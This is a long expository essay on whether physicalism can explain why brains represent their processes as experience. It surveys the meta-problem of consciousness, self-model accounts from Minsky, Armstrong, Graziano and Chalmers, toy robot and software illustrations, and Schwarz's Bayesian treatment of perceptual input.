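# Can a Physical Account of the Mind Explain Why Brain Processes Are Represented as Experience?

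## The question and its terms

Someone who looks at a red apple can say "there is a red apple" and also "I have an experience of it". The second remark is about phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, from the first-person point of view, to be in it. Physicalists hold that everything about the mind is physical or wholly fixed by physical facts, so they must explain in physical terms how a brain produces both remarks. They must also explain the experience itself, if there is such a thing. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether explaining the remarks and explaining the experience are the same task.

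### From the apple to the sentence

In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the Princeton neuroscientist Graziano (2024) traces both remarks through the brain of an imaginary speaker, Bob. The chain behind "there is a red apple" has four items. It starts with the thing represented, the apple, which reflects light into Bob's eyes and excites the rods and cones. His visual system uses their signals to build a low-level model, a pattern of neural activity that represents a round red object with a dent and a brown spot in particular places. The model feeds higher cognition, a network mostly in the parietal and frontal regions, where concepts such as *apple* and *red* have their own activity patterns. That network drives the speech areas, which drive the muscles that produce the sentence.

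The low-level model is automatic, so Bob cannot decide to have his visual system model a banana while he looks at an apple. It is also a simplification. The apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which Bob's eyes and brain compress into the few dimensions we call colour.

Bob's statement "I have an experience of it" can be traced backwards in the same way. Speech areas again produce the words, and higher cognition again supplies the thought. But the visual model contains information about the apple, not about Bob seeing it, so the thought must have another source. Graziano concludes that Bob's brain must also contain a model that represents him as having an experience.

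Bob can report something in his head only if some neural activity encodes it as information that his thinking and speech can use. This applies to experience too, so having an experience is not enough to explain why Bob says he has one. Graziano gives the example of blood flow. Bob's brain has an intricate pattern of blood flow at every moment, but he can't tell us anything about it by looking inward, because no part of his brain turns the pattern into information he can use.

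The argument is persuasive that some kind of encoding is needed, but less decisive about where it comes from. Graziano thinks it is an automatic, low-level model like the visual one, but Bob might instead have picked up the idea that he is conscious from the people around him. Graziano thinks this is unlikely because almost all people in all cultures seem to have a similar model. The argument also leaves open what, if anything, plays the role of the apple in the chain that leads to Bob's idea that he is conscious. It could be experience itself, some ordinary brain process, or nothing at all.

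### Representation, self-models and introspection

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines a representation as a part of a cognitive system that stands for or is about something else. Its content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the physical item that carries the content. The two need not resemble each other. Bob's model of the apple consists of firing neurons, but its content includes no neurons. Representations can also be wrong. Someone can mistake a white wall for a red one, and a person who believes in tree spirits represents something that probably does not exist. So the fact that a brain represents its owner as having experiences does not establish whether that representation is accurate.

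A self-model is a system's simplified internal representation of itself and its own states. Because his brain models his body, Bob can tell you with his eyes shut that his arm is in the air. The model is simplified, so he can't tell you anything about the arm's blood vessels. Brains also model their own cognitive states. This is useful because a creature that has judged itself to be in danger can make better use of that judgement if it also represents having made it.

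Introspection is narrower than self-monitoring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), it is, at minimum, a process that yields judgements only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening there now or was happening a moment ago. Many philosophers add that it takes some effort. A brain can monitor itself without its owner introspecting, so Bob's self-model can run in the background while he thinks about lunch. He introspects when he considers what he is experiencing and forms a judgement about it. Even then, he cannot access much of what his brain is doing, including the early stages of visual processing.

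Psychologists once used introspection as their main instrument. Sackur's *Introspection* (2026) describes how they now treat introspective reports as data to explain, recording what a person says about their own mind without assuming it is correct. Where a report conflicts with the best model built from neural and behavioural evidence, cognitive scientists side with the model. Few people object to that rule when the report concerns how someone reached a decision. Much of this debate is about whether the rule also covers the report that one is having an experience at all.

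### Two questions in one sentence

"Why does the brain represent its processes as experience?" can be a question about a representation. Bob's brain represents him as having an experience, and people with brains like his come to find experience baffling. The question is then what produces that representation and that bafflement. Philosophers call the problem of explaining the bafflement the meta-problem of consciousness.

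The same words can also be a question about experience. Suppose someone has explained exactly how the representation arises and how it leads Bob to speak. Why is there anything it is like to be Bob while this happens? This is the hard problem of why and how physical processes come with experience at all.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) introduced the hard problem by contrasting it with a list of "easy" ones. The easy problems are to explain how a brain tells stimuli apart and reacts to them, integrates information, reports its own states, directs attention and controls behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. He called them easy because we know what an answer would look like, though he expected the details to take a century or two. Each concerns a function, which for Chalmers is any causal role in producing behaviour, and explaining it functionally means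 showing how some mechanism performs it.

Most explanation in the higher-level sciences works this way. Someone who accepts that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA manages to be a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", since doing that job is all there is to being one. Chalmers argues that someone who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still ask, without any such mistake, why this processing is experienced, because the account of the functions leaves that question open. He allows that experience may turn out to have a function, but claims that explaining the function would not automatically explain the experience.

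That difference between the two complaints is very important. Chalmers supports it mainly by asking the reader to notice that the question about experience makes sense, unlike the question about genes. Someone who thinks that experience, like the gene, is just whatever does a certain job will reject this contrast.

### The explanatory gap

Twelve years earlier, Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, had identified the problem by comparing two identity statements, "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and here they stand in for whatever the physical basis of pain turns out to be. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it simply as whatever causes sensations of warmth, expands the mercury in thermometers and makes some gases rise. Physics and chemistry explain why moving molecules do these things, and after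 that there is nothing more about heat to understand.

The firing of C-fibres explains a good deal about pain in the same way, such as how a sharp object in the skin sets off avoidance. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibres seems to make them fit that feeling better than some other feeling. Levine makes the same point about colour, using R for the physical account of seeing red and G for that of seeing green. R does not explain why looking at a ripe apple is like *this* rather than like looking at a ripe cucumber, and we can just as easily imagine G underlying the experience that in fact goes with R. The explanatory gap is this apparent lack of any step from a physical description to the fact that a state feels as it does.

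The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued from much the same intuition that statements such as "pain is the firing of C-fibres" are false. He reasoned that such an identity, if true, could not have been otherwise, yet we can apparently conceive of pain without C-fibres and have no good way to explain that appearance away. Levine drew a weaker conclusion. We may be able to conceive of pain without C-fibres only because we do not understand how the two are connected, so the identity could still be true. Levine's argument therefore does not refute materialism (an older name for physicalism), but materialism still leaves something unexplained.

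A materialist might be untroubled by this, since some facts are brute. Nobody derives the gravitational constant from anything deeper, and few people consider that a flaw in physics. Levine replies that the constant belongs to fundamental physics, whereas experience occurs only in highly organised systems, and a materialist should expect facts about such systems to be intelligible in terms of lower-level facts. He concedes that he has no theory of intelligibility to support this, so his reply is only suggestive.

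Levine also draws a practical consequence. Suppose we meet aliens who behave exactly as if they feel pain, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic, with valves that open where our C-fibres fire. Pain could be the firing of C-fibres, or it could be the broader state of having either C-fibres fire or valves open. Levine can think of no evidence that would decide between the two.

### The meta-problem and its data

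Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, tries to explain why people think there is a hard problem. He focuses on problem intuitions, which are dispositions to judge that experience is hard to explain, non-physical, known in a special way or separable from function. Bob's remark "I have an experience of it" is only a report about experience, like "I am in pain". He expresses a problem intuition when he adds that he cannot see how a brain could produce such a thing. A theory might explain the report without helping to explain the puzzlement.

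Chalmers sorts the central intuitions into four classes:

- **Explanatory:** a complete account of what the brain does would still fail to explain consciousness.
- **Metaphysical:** consciousness is not a physical thing.
- **Knowledge:** it is hard for us to know what it is like to be a bat. (The well-known case of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen colour, also belongs here.)
- **Conceivability**, which Chalmers calls modal: the experience you have when you look at grass could be the one I have when I look at a tomato. The idea of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, falls into the same class.

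He considers the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions the most central, and he treats the claim that all four are widely shared as a working assumption that experiments could overturn.

Chalmers asks for a topic-neutral explanation of these intuitions, one that does not mention consciousness or any equivalent notion such as qualia, awareness or subjectivity. Explanations in terms of neurons, computations, representations or evolutionary history all qualify. Perhaps Bob finds consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling and he has noticed, but if we explained his intuitions that way, we would have to explain consciousness too, and would face the hard problem again. The description of what Bob believes must also be topic-neutral, such as "we have special properties that are hard to explain in physical terms", because on some views only a conscious being can have beliefs about consciousness.

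A topic-neutral explanation can leave out consciousness without implying that consciousness has no effects. We can explain a person's behaviour by describing the computations in the brain without mentioning neurons, even though neurons carry out those computations. A dualist who thinks that a non-physical mind acts on the brain could likewise accept an explanation that describes the pattern of the mind's effects without specifying what produces them. Some dualists think no such pattern exists. To accommodate them, Chalmers widens the task to either explaining the intuitions in topic-neutral terms or explaining why this can't be done.

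### Why nobody escapes it

Speech and judgement are things brains do, so the meta-problem is classed as one of the easy problems. Illusionists, who think that introspection misleads us about consciousness, have the most obvious reason to solve it. Those who go further and deny that phenomenal consciousness exists have to explain why it seems to exist, and that explanation makes up most of their theory. Their version of the meta-problem is called the illusion problem.

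Realists about experience, who hold that phenomenal consciousness exists, need a solution as well. If a realist proposes that some brain mechanism is the basis of consciousness, that mechanism should be closely connected to people's judgements that they are conscious. Chalmers points out that if the two were unconnected, the judgements would seem to be right only by luck. Many existing theories do not yet fully explain these judgements. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its many specialised systems. This helps explain how Bob can report the apple, since only widely available information reaches speech. But Graziano objects that the broadcast information is all about the apple. In its simplest form, the theory does not explain where the brain gets the information behind the claim "I have an experience of it",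 let alone why experience seems mysterious.

Physicalist realists must also explain why most of them feel drawn to the metaphysical intuition, which they think is false. Papineau (2011) attributes the whole impression of an explanatory gap to an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, so he has to ask why that conviction persists despite contrary evidence. Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is real and irreducible to brain mechanisms, does not expect a solution to the meta-problem to dissolve the hard problem. But he does expect it to rule out some theories of consciousness, since a theory should fit with the best explanation of why we talk about consciousness as we do.

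Strong illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, so fully explaining why it seems to exist would leave nothing else to explain. Physicalist realists reply that experience exists and is a physical process that we can think of in two very different ways. Dualists and others hold that experience exists and that no physical account will ever reduce it to something else.

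## Why a self-model would leave out physical facts

Whichever of these views is right, people's judgements about experience have causes. One way to look for them is to try to design a machine that would make the same judgements. We can start with a robot that has a camera, an arm, a speaker and an ordinary computer, and that can find an apple, pick it up and answer questions about what it is doing. If sensible engineering would lead this robot to describe its own states as something other than circuits at work, evolution may have led our brains to do the same for similar reasons. The argument doesn't require the robot to have experiences. Saying that it "judges" or "believes" something means only that it stores a piece of information, reasons with it and is disposed to say it.

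The approach is old. In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky (1965), a pioneer of artificial intelligence, tried to explain clearly why the question of how mental events relate to physical ones confuses us, rather than to settle the question itself.

### The robot's model of itself

Suppose the apple rolls behind a box. The robot should reach behind the box if it saw the apple go there, but look first if it only guessed. It therefore needs to store both where the apple is and whether it saw the apple there or inferred its position. Minsky gives a more general reason for a self-model. Solving a hard problem takes planning. The machine must split the problem into parts and decide how much effort to put into each, so it must represent its own goals and resources.

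The contents of a self-model depend on its users. By Minsky's definition, one thing is a model of another, for a given user, to the extent that the user can consult the first to answer questions about the second. The users of the robot's self-model are its planning and speech programs. They often need information about whether the robot has seen the apple, and almost never need the voltages in its camera chip.

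Minsky attributed people's belief in dualism to the structure of their self-models. He argued that a person's model of the world has roughly two parts, one for mechanical and geometrical matters and the other for goals, meanings and social life, and that their model of themselves divides in the same way. People consult this self-model when asked how tall they are. When asked what kind of thing they are, they have to describe the model itself, and because it has two parts, they answer that they have a body and a mind. Minsky doubted that a finished science of the brain would merge the parts. He thought neurophysiology was too remote from daily life to replace ordinary psychological explanations, just as quantum theory is too remote from most practical problems to replace chemistry. He predicted that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn about mind and matter as people are.

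This explains well why we have two vocabularies, but not why some mental states puzzle us much more than others. Beliefs and goals belong to the psychological part of the model as much as pain does. Chalmers points out that we represent our own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, without finding them mysterious in the way experiences are. Philosophers do find belief hard to explain, but it doesn't produce anything like the same conviction that a physical account must leave something out. An explanation of the problem intuitions that works equally well for beliefs therefore leaves out whatever is special about experience. The suggestion that our concepts of experience merely have few logical links to our physical concepts has the same problem, since our concept of belief also has few.

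The contrast was familiar long before Chalmers used it as a test. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted that knowing, believing and wanting are dispositions to behave in certain ways, but thought that sensations and mental images left an "intractable residue" that required some story about inner processes. Some people say that thinking also has an experience of its own, beyond any images or inner speech, so the test is not perfect. But it needs only a difference of degree, and fewer people say this than find sensations puzzling. The experience they describe is also less striking.

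### Leaving out the hardware

The robot's model of its own seeing contains nothing about chips or voltages, so the robot cannot discover them by introspection. This limit is called introspective opacity. Many explanations of the problem intuitions rely on it, including Dennett's comparison of consciousness with the icons on a computer screen.

Minsky denies that a complete self-model leads to a paradox in which each model must contain another without end, so this kind of regress does not make opacity inevitable. One can construct a Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised computer, that prints a full description of itself and also carries out any other computation. *Machine Self-Reference*, a University of Delaware web page, describes a robot with a transparent front that reads its own program in a mirror and copies it onto a board. There is no regress because the copy sits outside the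 robot. Minsky does accept one limit on self-analysis. No machine can analyse exactly what it is doing at every step while it does it, because it would never get past the first step.

So the robot's designers could include the hardware in its self-model, but they have little reason to, because it would use memory and time and help with almost nothing. Graziano says the brain's internal models are never fully accurate either.

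Opacity is also different from ignorance. Even if the robot stored its own wiring diagram, much as a neuroscientist knows about the visual cortex, its introspective reports would still mention only apples and seeing. Place notes that people can find that a cloud consists of tiny droplets by getting close enough to it, but they can't find nerve impulses crossing synapses by examining their own experience more closely. He did not think this counted against physicalism. We can't see electric charges by looking hard at lightning either, but we accept that lightning is a motion of electric charges because the theory of the charges explains why observers report a flash. By the same standard, he argued, consciousness is a brain process if brain processes can explain what people report when they introspect.

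A robot's self-model could leave out its hardware without implying that it has no hardware. To share our metaphysical intuition, the robot would also have to judge that its seeing is *not* a physical process. Armstrong's *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) is the classic attempt to explain how leaving out the physical facts leads to this judgment. Opponents of materialism had argued that mental processes do not appear to be brain processes, so materialists must admit that introspection at least creates the illusion that materialism is false. Armstrong replied that we should expect this illusion even if materialism is true. He compared it to a stage trick in which a dark cloth covers a woman's head against a dark background. The audience doesn't see that she has a head, so it seems to them that she has none. Similarly, Armstrong argued, we do not introspect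 that our experience is a brain process, so it seems to us that it isn't one.

Chalmers objects that people often fail to perceive something without perceiving its absence. A woman whose head is hidden behind someone else's does not look headless. You may have no idea how your computer runs a program, but the program doesn't seem non-physical in the way that consciousness does. Your beliefs don't seem non-physical in that way either, although introspection tells you nothing about their mechanism. The stage trick works because the cloth over the performer's head matches the background, so the audience sees roughly what it would see if her head were missing. Armstrong's comparison works only if something in introspection plays the same role as the matching cloth.

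When something is not recorded, it is sometimes reasonable to conclude that it is not so. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, you can conclude that no train leaves then, because railways try to list all their trains. The robot could reach Armstrong's conclusion if it treated its self-model as complete in the same way, but we would need to know why it would do so.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger offers part of an answer in *Being No One* (2003). He argues that introspection gives us the content of the brain's self-model but not the processing that constructs it, so we don't recognise it as a model and we take ourselves to be in direct contact with what it represents. A robot like this would have no record that its self-model is a simplification. But it could lack that record without believing that the model is complete, so Metzinger's account has the same gap as Armstrong's. Metzinger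 also aims mainly to explain mistaken beliefs about the self, and his explanation mentions the felt properties of experience, so it is not topic-neutral and does not explain why we believe in those properties.

Minsky describes one case in which people do fill a gap in their self-model with something non-physical. When we ask how our minds work, we recognise rules in some parts and not in others. We could attribute the rest to chance, but he thinks we dislike being subject to chance as much as we dislike being subject to laws. So we posit a will or spirit. We can say nothing more about it, because whenever we notice a regularity in it, we reassign that regularity to the part of the mind that follows rules. This explains how a gap could lead to belief in a non-physical agent. However, the explanation depends on a dislike of compulsion that Minsky traces to childhood, and it is hard to see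 how that dislike would affect our beliefs about how an apple looks.

### No further reasons

If you ask the robot why it says there is an apple on the table, it can answer that it is visually representing one. If you then ask why it says it is representing an apple, it has nothing to add, because it is simply in that state and has no access to the processes that produced it. If it also follows a rule that claims need reasons, it will treat its own states as basic evidence, which supports other claims and needs no support itself.

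This kind of direct access was central to Chalmers's own early explanation of the problem intuitions. On that account, opacity makes our knowledge of our states seem immediate, and we then represent the states as simple. In 1987 he had already argued that nearly every intelligent machine would claim to be conscious and find its consciousness baffling.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) summarises a different explanation of why consciousness seems so basic. Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposes that an internal memory system makes high-level recordings of some mental events, a model he calls the Cartesian Camcorder. The events are unconscious when they first occur, and we become conscious of them when other parts of the system replay the recording. The only way to check whether an event is conscious is to replay it, so every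 event we check turns out to be conscious and seems to have been conscious all along.

Both proposals have trouble with belief. The robot has no further reason for saying that it believes Canberra is in Australia, and Drescher's recordings include thoughts as well as sensations. The philosopher Andy Clark tries to distinguish experience from belief by pointing out that we know straight away which sense an experience involves, such as sight or smell. He suggests that a system with this kind of direct access will represent its experiences as having qualities. Chalmers replies that we also know straight away whether we believe something or merely want it, and it is unclear why one kind of access should matter so much more than the other.

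Chalmers thinks the best response is that we have a sense of being *acquainted* with our experiences, but arguably not with our beliefs. This sense has two elements. One is presentation, the impression that an experience is immediately before us, which would help to explain why we are so certain of having it. The other is revelation, the impression that introspection shows us the full nature of the experience. Revelation would supply what Armstrong's argument lacks, because if introspection seems to show everything about an experience and shows nothing physical, we will conclude that the experience is not physical. But this impression of completeness also needs explaining, and direct access alone does not explain it, because we have direct access to our beliefs too.

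### Simple qualities

Seeing red, unlike believing something about Canberra, seems to involve a quality. Place blamed much of the resistance to physicalism on a mistake about such qualities, which he called the phenomenological fallacy. People commit it when they treat a description of how things look as if it described items on an internal cinema screen. For example, if you stare at a red light and then look at a white wall, you may report a green after-image, although nothing on the wall or in your brain is green. If your report described an object that really was green, physics could not account for that object. According to Place, you are only saying that you are having the sort of experience you normally have when you look at a green patch of light.

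The robot would make this mistake if it assumed that every quality it reports must belong to some object. The proposal handles the comparison with belief reasonably well, since nobody who thinks about Canberra is tempted to believe that there is a Canberra inside their head. Chalmers objects that many people who firmly reject inner green objects are still just as puzzled about why representing a green patch should involve any experience.

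A more promising explanation starts from colour vision. The robot's camera receives a mixture of wavelengths from each surface, and the robot needs to tell which surfaces are alike, for example to pick out ripe apples. Recording how similar each of a thousand surfaces is to every other would take 499,500 comparisons. Giving each surface a position on three axes, red-green, blue-yellow and brightness, takes only 3,000 numbers, and the distance between two positions shows how similar the surfaces are. These numbers contain nothing about wavelengths or pigments, and they vary independently of a surface's location and shape. As far as the robot can tell, therefore, redness is a basic property that does not consist of anything else. The philosopher Richard Hall calls such colours "dummy properties", because the code is useful even if nothing in the world has them.

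Derk Pereboom and others extend this idea to introspection. The robot also needs to keep track of similarities among its own states, and it has no access to their physical make-up. It would therefore be efficient to represent those states as having simple qualities too. This is primitive quality attribution. (Some theorists reach a similar result from a probabilistic account of perception, in which the brain infers the qualities.)

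Drescher makes this idea precise with an example from the programming language Lisp. A "gensym" is a symbol with no parts or properties that the program can detect, apart from its identity. The program can check whether two gensyms are the same, but not what makes them different. As Open Philanthropy reports, Drescher suggests that the felt qualities of sensations work like this. We can tell red from green but can't describe what makes red the way it is, because the relevant part of the brain receives only the information that they differ. On this view, an outside observer could in principle find out how the brain computes the quality, even though we lack access to that process. If the brain's code for colours also included some of the distances between them, that would explain why orange seems closer to red than to blue.

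*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small working example built by the programmer Buck Shlegeris. The program "experiences" colours as numbers from 0 to 255 and stores them in memory. Its reasoning system, an automatic theorem prover, can use only the sizes of the differences between those numbers. It can therefore work out whether the first colour was closer to the second or the third, but when someone asks whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know. It still judges that each colour has some definite value of its own.

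The program also concludes that inverted spectra are possible, so that another agent's red might be its green, once it is told that other agents talk about colours as it does and can't access absolute values either. The information it has doesn't rule this out, because replacing every colour number *c* with 255 − *c* keeps the size of every difference the same. Colours 20 and 21, for example, become 235 and 234, which still differ by 1. Two agents with opposite codes would therefore agree about every comparison.

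This is impressive for such a simple program, and it shows that at least one conceivability intuition doesn't require a complex mechanism. The program's third judgement is that an agent cannot be mistaken about its own experiences, which follows from a small theory of illusion that Shlegeris wrote into its axioms. But none of the three judgements is that experience is non-physical. Shlegeris reports that he could not directly express Armstrong's inference in the logic he was using, and thought he might need a logic that allows conclusions by default. So the program lacks the step that is hardest to justify in the philosophical argument. Muehlhauser did not think the program answered the complaint that such theories lack detail. He had hoped that programming a proposed mechanism would clarify its merits about one time in five, and he lowered that estimate after trying a few.

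Primitive quality attribution does better than opacity or direct access at separating experience from belief. The robot represents its belief as a relation to a complex content and can report that the belief concerns a city and a country, but it can't break its red down in the same way. However, Chalmers explains that many philosophers deny that experiences even seem to have simple qualities of their own. When you look at a leaf, the green seems to belong to the leaf, and introspection seems to add only that you are aware of it. If that is right, the code for colours already supplies the quality, and introspection doesn't have to add another. A further problem is that most people can accept that apples lack the simple redness they appear to have, but find it much harder to accept the same about their own experiences.

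### Being aware of the apple

The leaf example suggests that the self-model may simplify awareness of a quality as well as the quality itself. When the robot sees the apple, light reflects off the apple into the camera, the computer processes the signal, and the result affects what the robot plans and says. The self-model doesn't need most of this detail. It can store just the robot, the apple and a single relation between them, "sees". Sometimes the robot may be unsure whether the apple is there, so it also needs a relation that can hold when there is no apple, such as "is visually aware of". Representing the process as a single relation in this way is primitive relation attribution. Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's simplified model of attention has a similar structure. Chalmers thinks the relation being simplified is more likely to be perception or representation in general,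 since people naturally assume that they are conscious of everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it.

On this account, the robot has a complicated causal relation to a complicated surface, but it would represent this as a simple relation to a simple quality. It would have trouble matching its awareness of red to anything in its wiring diagram, because it represents neither the awareness nor the red as having parts that could correspond to parts of the diagram.

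But a designer could just as well store "believes" as a simple relation. Chalmers considers three replies. Perhaps the functions of belief are easier to represent, so the self-model does not need to treat belief as simple. Perhaps the strongest intuitions arise only when a simple relation and a simple quality occur together, as in perception but not in belief. Or perhaps the relation of awareness seems to acquaint us with the quality, while belief does not seem to acquaint us with anything. He finds the last reply the most promising.

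The second reply has the advantage of using only mechanisms the robot already has, but it is incomplete, because simplifying a relation and a quality together does not always produce a mystery. The robot can represent itself as holding a red apple without any details of motors or pigments, and nothing about holding is puzzling. That may be because the robot can look at its gripper and see what holding involves, whereas nothing it could observe in its circuits would look like awareness. If so, the mystery depends partly on simplification and partly on the robot's inability to recognise the same state from the outside.

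### A machine that labels itself conscious

*A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a self-model of this general kind in more formal detail. Its "Conscious Turing Machine" (CTM) is a mathematical version of global workspace theory with more than ten million specialised processors. About ten times a second, each processor submits a small chunk of information to a competition, and the winning chunk enters a short-term memory that broadcasts it to all the processors. For a suitable scoring function *f*, a chunk's chance of winning is its score divided by the total score of all submitted chunks. The Blums define conscious awareness as the processors' reception of the broadcast, and acknowledge that this definition does not prove that the machine feels conscious.

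To explain why their machine would feel conscious, the Blums give it a Model of the World processor, which builds a sparse model of the machine. If a thought consistently leads to an arm moving, the processor tags the arm as part of the self. When broadcasts show that the machine is thinking about its own consciousness, the processor tags the machine in the model as "conscious". The Blums say that no individual processor feels anything. They propose that the machine as a whole feels conscious partly because all its processors receive the information that it is conscious. They note that this is close to Graziano's theory.

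The tag would explain why the machine says it is conscious, but not much about why it would find consciousness puzzling, because it could label itself "conscious" as routinely as it labels itself "has two arms". The processor also adds the tag only after the machine has begun to think about its own consciousness, so those thoughts need a separate explanation. The Blums could reply that the tag gets its meaning from the machine's inner language, which can express smells, faces and pains. But they describe its word for pain as standing for a terribly unpleasant sensation, and a topic-neutral explanation can't take sensations for granted. The tag also doesn't distinguish experience from belief, since the same processor could just as easily tag the machine as a believer.

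### Why experience would seem fully revealed

Chalmers combines the parts he thinks survive these objections. On this account, our self-models do not reveal the mechanisms behind our states. Perception attributes simple qualities to things, and introspection attributes to us a simple relation of awareness to those qualities. We seem to know immediately that we stand in this relation, and to be acquainted with the qualities. He says the result is in some respects closer to a detailed description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. That seems fair for acquaintance but too modest for the rest, because there are good engineering reasons for a robot to have an opaque self-model and simple codes, and Shlegeris's program shows that such codes can produce some of the right judgements.

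The philosopher Bernard Molyneux (2012) argues that a smart, self-reflective robot could become puzzled in another way. It would run into its own version of the hard problem when it tried to identify the states it knows from the inside with states it can describe objectively. This would lead to a regress, so the robot would never finish reducing the first to the second. Chalmers is sceptical, and it isn't obvious why the same problem wouldn't arise for the robot's beliefs, which it also knows from the inside.

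Simple codes might help to explain the sense of revelation. If the robot searches its self-model for what its belief about Canberra involves, it finds a city, a country and a relation between them, but it finds nothing if it searches for what red consists of. When Shlegeris's program finds nothing in this way, it answers that it doesn't know. A person with a sense of revelation concludes that there is nothing more to know, as if the self-model were complete. A programmer could easily build a robot that does this too, since some programming languages already treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. But we would still need to explain why evolution or a good designer would apply that rule to the qualities of experience, when "I don't know" would be more accurate and seems just as useful.

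## Sensory qualities as quantities the brain infers

If red were just a label the robot needed for some other purpose, the robot could reasonably conclude that there is nothing more to red. In *Imaginary Foundations*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) describes such a purpose. He was mainly working on a problem about evidence, namely how your beliefs should change when light hits your eyes.

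### A cloth by candlelight

Bayesian theories treat degrees of belief as probabilities. In the simplest version, you learn some proposition E and replace your old probability for every proposition A with its old probability given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

This is conditioning, and it makes E certain, because the probability of E given E is 1. But when you look out of the window and see rain, E can't be "it is raining", because you might be looking at a film set, and how seriously you should take that possibility depends on what else you believe. The classical empiricists thought E describes how things appear to you. Schwarz points out that people can be wrong about how things appear, and that it is unclear how facts about appearances would fit into a naturalistic account of the mind.

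The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to avoid assuming such certainty. In his best-known example, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but it could be blue or, much less likely, violet. The glimpse changes the observer's probabilities for all three colours without making any of them certain. The observer also has a view about how likely the cloth is to sell, depending on its colour.

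| Colour | Probability before | Probability after | Chance of sale | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 2.33 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.125 |

Jeffrey's rule covers cases like this. Take a list of possibilities E_i, exactly one of which is true, and let q_i be the new probability of each. Then for any proposition A:

P_new(A) = Σ_i P_old(A | E_i) × q_i

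Before the glimpse, the probability of a sale was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42. The rule assumes that the glimpse gives information about the sale only by giving information about the colour, so the probability of a sale given each colour stays the same.

The rule gives us no way to find the numbers 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Rudolf Carnap pointed this out to Jeffrey in a letter in 1957. Carnap had considered a similar rule and given it up because he couldn't solve this "input problem". We can't solve it by assigning a fixed set of q's to each type of glimpse, because the q's also depend on the observer's earlier beliefs. Suppose a second observer knows that nine-tenths of the cloth in the shop is violet. If the same glimpse also raised this observer's probability for green to 0.7, their knowledge of the shop would have no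 effect on the result.

Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, uses a medical example to show how much this matters. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test detects 90% of cases and also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone reads a result in the dark and is "80% sure" that it is positive. If 80% is the reader's final degree of belief, Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% chance of disease. But 80% could instead describe the strength of the evidence, meaning that what the reader saw is four times as likely with a positive result as with a negative one. In that case, the chance of disease is only 3%, because only about 6% of all tests are positive, and evidence of that strength should leave the reader only about 20% sure that this one is.

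The second calculation uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It adds an item to the model to represent the uncertain observation, then conditions on that item in the ordinary way. Schwarz proposes something similar for perception in general.

### The extra proposition

Schwarz also imagines designing a robot. A red cube under white light can produce the same camera signal as a white cube under red light, so the robot can't identify the scene from the signal alone. It could store how often each scene is present when the signal arrives, but it would then ignore everything else it knew, like the second observer with a fixed 0.7. It does better to store how probable the signal is in each scene and combine this with its earlier beliefs.

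We can recover these likelihoods from Jeffrey's example. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each colour's probability changed, and these factors are in the ratio 56:20:3. Suppose the glimpse makes the robot certain of a further proposition, *s*, and the robot already took the probabilities of *s* given green, blue and violet to be in that ratio. Multiplying the old probabilities by these numbers gives 0.3 × 56 = 16.8, 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Dividing by their total, 24, gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Ordinary conditioning therefore lowers the chance of a sale to 0.42, the same result as before.

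The same ratio works for the observer who expects violet. That observer starts with 0.05 for green, 0.05 for blue and 0.9 for violet, and the glimpse changes these to about 0.43, 0.15 and 0.42. The q's are different, but they don't have to be specified separately.

So far, the robot could keep these ratios in its camera software without having any proposition *s* among its beliefs. Schwarz's case for including *s* is clearest when the robot looks twice. If it applied 56:20:3 again, its probability for green would rise from 70% to 88%, but a second look from the same place in the same light provides almost no new information. A robot that remembers *s* can expect to receive it again whatever colour the cloth is, so receiving it hardly changes its probabilities.

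Misleading light raises a similar difficulty, which *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* discusses as an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg. Suppose the robot initially treats the colour of the cloth and the colour of the light as unrelated, and applies Jeffrey's rule to the cloth's colours alone. The two will still be unrelated after the update, so if the robot then discovers that the candle stood behind green glass, it will have no reason to become less confident that the cloth is green. Keeping *s* in memory gives it a reason, because under green light *s* might be about equally likely for all three colours, in which case the probability of green should fall back to 0.3.

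We could say that *s* represents a particular signal from the camera, because that signal makes the robot certain of *s*. But the robot doesn't need any information about signals. Schwarz says the new propositions could be bare tags such as "A", "B" and "C". If engineers fitted a new camera with different electrical outputs, they would have to change which signal triggers which tag, but they might not have to change anything in the robot's database.

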